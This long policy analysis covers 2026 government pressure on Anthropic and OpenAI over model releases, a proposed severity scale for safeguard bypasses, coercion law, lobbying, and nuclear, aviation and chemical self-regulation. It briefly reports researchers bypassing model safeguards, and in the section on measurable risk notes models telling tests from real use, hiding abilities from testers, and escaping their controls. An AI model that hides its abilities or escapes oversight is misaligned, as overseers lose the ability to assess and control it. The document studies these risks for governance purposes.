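Nothing on the list gives officials the power to amend Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or to punish a breach of it. But the department had just shown that it could punish the company severely without that power. The early access is also only partly new, because Anthropic had already let government experts test its models for nearly two years. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a further commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Neither side has explained what "releases" covers.

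The scale addresses a real gap. In June nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a bypass was, and a source told Axios that one might have averted the export controls. The draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
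- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. A bypass that scores zero on the question about existing tools scores zero overall. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored zero because other models could do the same things. Officials who believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have scored it much higher. They could have used the scale to identify exactly where they disagreed with the company, but not to resolve the disagreement.

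Measuring a bypass against existing tools also has a drawback. Anthropic illustrates the method with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today would score zero because every scanner already can. That makes sense for an old flaw, but if one careless developer releases a model that helps with a new kind of attack, a bypass that unlocks the same help in a rival's model could also score zero. The least careful company would then lower the standard for the others. The same could happen under OpenAI's rule, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones.

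### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials since before the order against Anthropic. On 25 June reports emerged that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

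OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after releasing it to the partners.

The government clearly influenced the timing, since OpenAI said it would have preferred a different kind of release. It's harder to say what else changed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

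### Does a licensing system now exist in practice?

When a source said the government had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

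President Trump's June order rules out licensing under its section on voluntary testing. But another clause in the Federal Register text leaves every agency's existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route.

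In June, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. According to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials were deciding by mid-July which organisations got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. After the controls on Mythos ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could have it.

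Something close to licensing existed that summer for the most capable cyber models. Companies had no legal duty to wait, so it depended on what they expected to happen if they refused. In some ways this left them worse off than a formal licensing system, in which applicants normally know the criteria, get a decision with reasons and can appeal. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the government's unpublished framework covered.

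However, the evidence comes mainly from two companies over a few weeks. OpenAI's later delay of Astra began with its own safety framework, and the company asked government agencies to test the model. A frontier developer releasing a model over officials' objections would be a much better test of whether permission is necessary.

Anthropic doesn't oppose the government having power over model releases in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The company objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process set out in law.

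### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic said the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the standard of recalling models over a narrow bypass to the whole industry. Whether this is right depends on what standard the government used.

Anthropic is right if any bypass at all justifies a recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around developers' safeguards. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked across a wide range of harmful requests. That is a more serious kind of failure than the one Anthropic described in Fable, but it did not lead to a recall.

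The government seems to have had a narrower standard in mind. An official said other models on the market were not the same kind of threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a bypass matters only if the model is capable enough to be dangerous. This standard would explain why officials left GPT-5.5 alone, and it would have exempted most models available in June. But it would still apply to each new frontier model that reached Mythos's level, as GPT-5.6 did within weeks, so it would delay the releases that matter most to the leading developers.

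Sacks's account suggests a further condition, that the company must also have refused to fix the bypass. The standard would then halt very little, because developers can usually fix a particular bypass once they know about it. This version fits the outcome best. Fable returned with a block on one known method, although Anthropic still said perfect resistance was probably impossible, and GPT-5.6 became publicly available nine days after the controls on Fable ended.

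## Threats, persuasion and bargaining power

In June 2026 US officials got OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, without issuing an order. A government can bring about such a change through persuasion, an offer or a threat. Persuasion changes what the company believes, for example by showing it that a safeguard fails. The government can also offer to make the company better off if it complies, or threaten to make it worse off if it doesn't.

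Whether a government's proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what the company could otherwise expect. Suppose the law entitles an AI company to a decision on a building permit within 60 days. An official who offers to decide on time if the company adopts a new safety policy is threatening a delay.

### The legal line between persuasion and coercion

American courts have distinguished threats from persuasion mainly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for minors. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court held that a distributor who stopped selling the books had not done so voluntarily.

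The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, said that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and raised breaches of insurance law. She allegedly told them that she would be less interested in breaches unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if true. It didn't matter whether Lloyd's heard a threat or an inducement, because a promise to "look the other way" can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute.

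Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four questions that several appeals courts ask:

- What words and tone did the official use?
- Does the official have regulatory power over the listener?
- Did the listener take the remarks as a threat?
- Did the official refer to bad consequences?

No single answer decides a case. The Supreme Court uses the questions to help judge whether a reasonable person would have understood the official to be threatening government action to punish or suppress speech.

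The Supreme Court could have clarified the test for coercion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The plaintiffs argued that federal officials had coerced social media companies into removing posts, but the Court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue) and did not decide whether the officials had coerced the companies. An AI company that officials pressed directly would have less trouble with standing, though it might not want to sue a government it depends on.

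Winning in court may not help much either. After the NRA's victory, an appeals court found that Vullo had immunity and dismissed the suit again, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*.

The test also protects only speech, and much of a safety policy isn't obviously speech. *Vullo* clearly applies if an official pushes a company to stop criticising the government's testing methods, but if the official wants another month of tests before a release, the company would probably have to rely on other arguments, such as that the official lacks legal authority. The two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic disagreed about whether speech was the reason for it.

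### An invented case: the compliment and the permit

Suppose a developer has applied to a state agency for a permit to power a new data centre. The head of the agency tells the developer's chief executive that a rival's safety policy is "a model for the whole industry". Unlike the developer, the rival doesn't publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests. As the meeting ends, the official adds, "Your permit is still on my desk, by the way." A week later the developer stops publishing its results.

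The official spoke in a friendly tone and mentioned no penalty, which both point towards persuasion. But the official controls the permit, and the Court said in *Vullo* that people feel less free to ignore an official with greater and more direct authority over them. The developer's quick change of policy suggests that it took the remark as a threat. Publishing test results is speech, so the constitutional test applies. A court would probably let the case go ahead, particularly if the agency had no other reason to bring up the permit.

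Small changes to the facts could reverse the result. If the official worked for a different agency and had only heard about the application, the remark would carry much less weight. If the developer had asked about the permit first, the official might only have been answering. If the developer had already planned to stop publishing, the government wouldn't have influenced its policy, even if the remark was improper.

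### The Defense Production Act

Officials can also gain leverage from powers they never use. The most important of these in American AI policy is the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates its main powers:

| Power | What the government can demand | Use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information (Title VII) | Reports from companies | Biden's 2023 order required reports on training, red-team results and model weights |
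| Priority (Title I) | That a company fill defence orders first | Not in dispute |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | That a company accept a contract, or distribute its goods and services as the president directs | Probably what Hegseth threatened in February 2026 |

The Defense Production Act's allocation power goes furthest of these and is the least tested. The government used it to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise. The power also depends on Congress renewing the Act, because the extension in force in February 2026 ran only until that September.

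Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on what the Pentagon would have demanded from Anthropic. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government on this point.

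If the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the company would have had a stronger case, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. A court might also find that training decisions are a form of expression, though the question is unsettled. In that case, the government would be forcing Anthropic to express values it rejects.

Hegseth's position was also awkward because he threatened both to compel supply of Claude as essential to defence and to exclude it as a security risk. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that he was turning the Act against American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling supply in favour of the designation. But a threat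 like this can work even if it wouldn't survive in court. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker, who wrote that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", though it wasn't sufficient with Anthropic.

### Youngstown and state control of AI

A president who wants to go beyond such statutes faces the limit set in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the statutes that allowed seizures, including the Defense Production Act as it then stood.

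Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has prohibited it. A president who ordered the seizure of OpenAI's data centres without authorisation from Congress would therefore be in a poor legal position. The government's position would be much stronger if a new statute authorised the seizure and the owners were fairly compensated.

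Some people want the state to have that kind of control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Earlier that year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. Partial control is also possible. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain company decisions. A similar share in a frontier AI developer could let the president veto model releases.

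The best argument for state control is probably security, since private companies struggle to protect model weights from foreign governments. A single project would also end the race between American companies, but it could intensify the race between countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see an American Manhattan Project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Full control would also give all five powers over the safety rules to the government building the models, so nobody outside the project could enforce the rules.

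### How fallbacks affect a bargain

A fallback is what a party to a negotiation gets if there is no agreement. The equal-split rule is a simple way to see why it matters. Each side gets its own fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

company's share = company's fallback + ½ × (total − both fallbacks)

Suppose a company and a state can create something worth 100 by agreeing on terms for a model. Without a deal, the company could earn 40 from other customers and the state could get 30 from another supplier. The agreement adds 30, and an even split gives each side 15 on top of its fallback. The first row of the table shows this result, and each other row changes one fallback.

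| Situation | Company's fallback | State's fallback | Added by agreement | Company gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have alternatives | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| The state can shut the model down | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The state has no substitute supplier | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |

In the second row, the state gains 15 without shutting anything down, as long as it can make the company believe that it would. After the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, every American developer had reason to believe such a threat.

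A threat is worth less if carrying it out would also hurt the state. Suppose the state itself relies on the model, so that a shutdown would reduce both fallbacks to 10. The two sides would then split the total 50–50, and the state would gain only 5 from the threat. Under this rule, a threat helps the state only if carrying it out would damage the company's fallback more than the state's own.

The rule assumes that both sides know each other's fallbacks and always reach a deal that benefits both, but Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to a deal in March and still didn't reach one. One reason may be that both were thinking about later negotiations, since a party that gives in to one threat invites another. Anthropic also regarded its limits as a matter of conscience, which is hard to express as a number of points, as the rule requires.

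The rule also leaves out effects on the public. A company and a state could both gain from an agreement that weakens a safeguard, for instance if the company saves money and the state gets a more useful weapon. Under the rule, this agreement would count as a success even if it left everyone else less safe.

### Where companies get their bargaining power

A company's most durable advantage is probably its knowledge of its own models. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee et al., 2026), an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, points out that only the developer can initially see a model's most dangerous capabilities. Since the June 2026 order is voluntary, the government sees only the models that developers choose to show it. CAISI, with a budget of about $15 million, can't do much to close this information gap. But outsiders can also discover things about a company's models, as Anthropic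 found when Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards.

A company has more bargaining power while the government has few alternatives to its product. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier AI tool available in classified settings, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. That put Anthropic in a strong position in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the advantage shrank once xAI and OpenAI made their own agreements.

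Politicians who want investment have a reason to keep AI companies happy, because a company can often choose where to build a data centre. The company's bargaining position weakens after construction because it can't easily move the data centre, as oil companies found after investing in foreign concessions. The promise of a data centre may also be losing its political value. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

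Companies also spend heavily on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They had spent roughly $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the previous quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid 111 lobbyists and Meta paid 86, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

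These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic has supported stricter rules that Meta would probably oppose, so adding up their spending exaggerates the pressure for or against such rules.

### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

The same division exists in campaign spending. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, supported opposing policies in the 2026 midterms. The figures below come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of Citation Needed's tracker, which is run by the writer Molly White.

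| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the network's parent organisation |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
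| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

In June, Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future had helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly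 wasn't working.

Election results don't capture the spending's full effect. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might avoid sponsoring a similar bill. But the networks spent much of their money on safe seats, where a candidate who was going to win anyway has less reason to be grateful or afraid.

### How companies changed the June 2026 order

The making of President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity suggests that direct access to a president can matter more than either kind of spending. The administration began work on the order after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model's risks.

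The May draft asked developers for up to 90 days of early access. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. In the previous day he had spoken to his adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's sources said that the three, along with sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Musk publicly denied pressing for this, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

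The companies were divided. OpenAI supported the draft, according to Semafor. One of Axios' sources called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Another questioned why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws, and asked whether 90 days of access would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to test it. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Many of his supporters, however, favoured regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*).

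On 2 June Trump signed a revised order in private. It cut the 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations, while the Treasury kept its role. The text was otherwise substantially the same, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Its managing director, Sean Cooksey, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war", though he might have won the battle over the delay.

The evidence that the objectors got the window shortened is fairly good but not conclusive. The change came within two weeks of their calls and weakened the most demanding provision for developers. But Trump already disliked regulation and might have opposed a 90-day window even if he had heard from no one. The objectors also had a strong bargaining position, because if nobody agreed on a text, there would be no order, which suited them well.

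Loring and colleagues argue that the administration saw little safety value in the window, since it was willing to cut two-thirds of it for the sake of competitiveness. That may be too harsh, because officials could have thought a month was enough to test a model's cyber skills. OpenAI's own assessment of Astra took about that long.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, but Juan Londono of the Cato Institute warned that the NSA director's discretion over which models to cover could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, but it used its export powers rather than the order.

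## Comparison with nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Under the June 2026 order, officials see a new AI model before its release only if the developer agrees. A nuclear operator or an aircraft maker needs government permission to start. Chemical companies wrote many of their own safety rules after a disaster, much as frontier developers do now. Companies in all three industries have done some of the policing themselves, with very different results.

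### Nuclear power: federal licences and peer review

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and required them to get a federal licence to build or run a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, writes and amends the rules, inspects the plants, and can fine an operator or shut a reactor. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) puts the NRC's budget at $1 billion a year and its staff at about 4,000. The NRC holds public hearings on licences, and its members can't discuss a pending case privately with the applicant.

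The NRC also sets numerical goals for acceptable risk. Under its 1986 safety goals, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in any other accident. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the goal is a yearly risk of no more than 5 in 10 million. In practice, the NRC uses a simpler benchmark, a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. Engineers estimate this chance by working through the combinations of equipment failure, lost power and human error that could cause such damage. If 100 reactors were all exactly at the benchmark, one core would suffer serious damage every century on average. Missing these goals doesn't in itself put a plant in breach of the law, but outsiders can use them as a standard for arguing that a plant is too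 dangerous.

Licensing didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to licensing, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One chief executive, Walter McCarthy, told the others that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee", because one more accident could close all their plants. The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

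In *Changing Business as Usual*, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model. The commission found that INPO inspected every site every two years. About 20 people, roughly two-thirds of them on loan from the industry, spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

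INPO has no legal power to fine an operator or close a plant, but it puts pressure on operators in other ways. Once a year its president shows the plants' grades to the operators' chief executives at a private meeting, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that this was "management by embarrassment". The industry's mutual insurer also charges lower premiums for plants with good grades, and an operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant, and the NRC can shut it.

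These pressures combined at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

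INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees found their wording very cautious, because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive says this made discussions more candid. But the public can't check the results.

American nuclear plants have become more reliable since Three Mile Island. A nuclear plant normally runs whenever it can, so its output as a share of the maximum is a good measure of reliability. The average share rose from under 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO probably contributed, but Taylor and Wolak also point to changes at the NRC, mergers, and payment schemes that rewarded plants for running more. The record doesn't show how much each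 of these factors contributed.

### Aviation: checks by the maker's own staff

An American aircraft maker can't sell a new type of airliner for passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA writes the rules, but it can delegate many of the checks to authorised employees of the maker, who act on the FAA's behalf. This saves public money and uses people who know the aircraft well, but these employees may have to report problems that would delay their employer's product.

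The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In each crash, a false reading set it off repeatedly.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had not classed MCAS as critical to safety. According to Good Morning America, the committee concluded that the company had played down the program's novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Business Jet Traveler reports several cases in which Boeing's authorised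 employees didn't pass safety information to the FAA. In some of these cases, an employee had raised a concern inside the company in 2016.

Better reporting by these employees might not have been enough. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The House committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but some of its central points don't depend on political judgment. For instance, both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had followed the rules, which would mean the rules had let a dangerous aircraft through.

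The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken, and air safety had improved greatly while delegation was in use. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who does delegated work. Before it delegates checks on critical design features, it must also review the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. Makers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command, and supervisors face penalties for putting undue pressure on employees who do delegated work. An expert panel required by the law found in 2024 that Boeing's arrangements had improved but still left room for retaliation against those employees.

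OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also judge their own employer's products. But they don't act for a regulator, so no regulator can take the job back the way the FAA did in November 2019, when it decided to inspect each new 737 MAX itself before delivery.

### Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Canadian companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

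The programme supplemented existing laws. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for at least the first decade.

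King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the programme's own assessments. They measured each company's performance in four steps:

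1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest, and added up each plant's emissions.
2. They estimated what a plant of that size in the same line of business would normally emit in that year.
3. They compared the plant's actual emissions with the estimate. A plant that emitted more than expected was a poor performer.
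4. They averaged the results across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked the change from year to year.

Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The difference in their rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The results are therefore no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

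Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the second analysis depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left. They tried to solve this problem by using pressures on a company's other plants. If regulators make Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but this doesn't directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. Their final estimate was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. In an earlier draft, they had found smaller increases, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the exact figure is doubtful.

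The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Another method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion costs a company a lot of money and attracts attention, whereas a slow leak may do neither.

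Responsible Care may also have protected companies' reputations without making their plants cleaner. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed. The decrease benefited members but weakened one of their reasons to watch each other.

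### Which conditions for self-regulation hold for AI?

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses three ways such programmes fail. Poor performers may join to improve their image, members may stop trying after joining, and non-members may benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" with the power to impose penalties may be needed to prevent these failures. INPO had such an outsider, the NRC, but Responsible Care did not. Four conditions seem to matter most, and frontier AI only partly meets each one.

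**Shared exposure to an accident.** Nuclear operators policed each other because one accident could have closed them all, since electricity has other sources. Taylor and Wolak point out that banks had less reason to police each other because governments consider finance essential. AI developers currently look more like the banks. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued only OpenAI, though the incident also added to pressure for laws binding every developer. AI companies also compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and a rival's shutdown can bring them customers.

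**An informed regulator.** INPO spent $99 million in 2010 and paid its experts industry salaries. CAISI has about $15 million a year and can't order developers to do anything. California's attorney general can sue a developer but has no comparable testing staff. The European AI Office comes closest to combining expertise with legal force, although its enforcement powers are only a few months old. A voluntary programme without such a regulator can fail badly. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ran one that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis.

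**Measurable risk.** No frontier developer has published a risk limit as precise as the NRC's benchmark, and outside assessors gave every company low marks for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues note that a stated limit makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards. But even a precise limit would be hard to apply, because models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that models are increasingly able to distinguish the two. Counting near misses is more practical. Nuclear plants count automatic shutdowns, and AI companies could count the times a model escapes its controls. However, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of such cases, so outsiders would need a way to check the count.

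**Outside inspection.** OpenAI has let four organisations evaluate its models on site, and six companies must appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026. None of these inspectors has to produce grades that can be compared across companies, and no insurer or regulator is known to act on their findings. Inspection alone may not achieve much. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

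INPO's use of inspectors from other operators would be hard to copy because AI companies guard their training methods. *Changing Business as Usual* raises similar worries about trade secrets and antitrust law in the oil industry. Still, Amazon's test of Anthropic's Fable was something like a peer inspection, since Amazon also develops AI models. With no agreed grading scale or procedure for disputes, the test ended in an export order rather than a grade.

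### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI…* (Belfield, 2024) argues that frontier AI is in some ways easier to oversee than nuclear technology. Training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres, and only five to ten companies need overseeing. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59. Belfield proposes that developers submit safety cases before large training runs, as nuclear operators do for their plants, and that regulators eventually decide whether a risky model can be released.

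Belfield's argument depends on AI progress continuing to require enormous computing power. He accepts that it would be much weaker if better algorithms let smaller groups catch up. The best open-weight models are already only months behind the leaders. Even if a club of five companies enforced strict rules on its members, it might only briefly keep a dangerous capability from others.

The speed of AI development is another problem. Reactors stay in one place and use a small number of known designs for decades, so inspectors can return every two years and make fair comparisons. An INPO inspection takes five or six weeks, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be critical. The nuclear, aviation and chemical industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that this may not work for AI, because some harms could be irreversible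 and a model might hide its abilities from testers. AI companies must also worry about misuse by their own customers, which is a much smaller concern for a nuclear operator.

Some critics of licensing fear that AI development would stall as nuclear construction did in the United States, where no company completed a new plant between 1996 and 2012. Regulation was only one cause, along with high building costs and cheap gas. But the comparison shows that an industry can have a good safety record while building very little, and people who expect great benefits from AI would consider a similar slowdown a serious loss.

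These objections are strongest against copying nuclear rules in detail. They don't explain why an AI company should be the only judge of its own compliance, which neither the nuclear nor the aviation system allows. In the way it divides the five powers, frontier AI most resembles the early Responsible Care programme, although California and the EU can now punish some breaches:

| Power | Nuclear power (US) | Aviation (US) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Frontier AI (US and EU) |
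|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The NRC, with further standards from INPO | The FAA | The trade association, but each company sets its targets | The company, within duties set by California and the EU |
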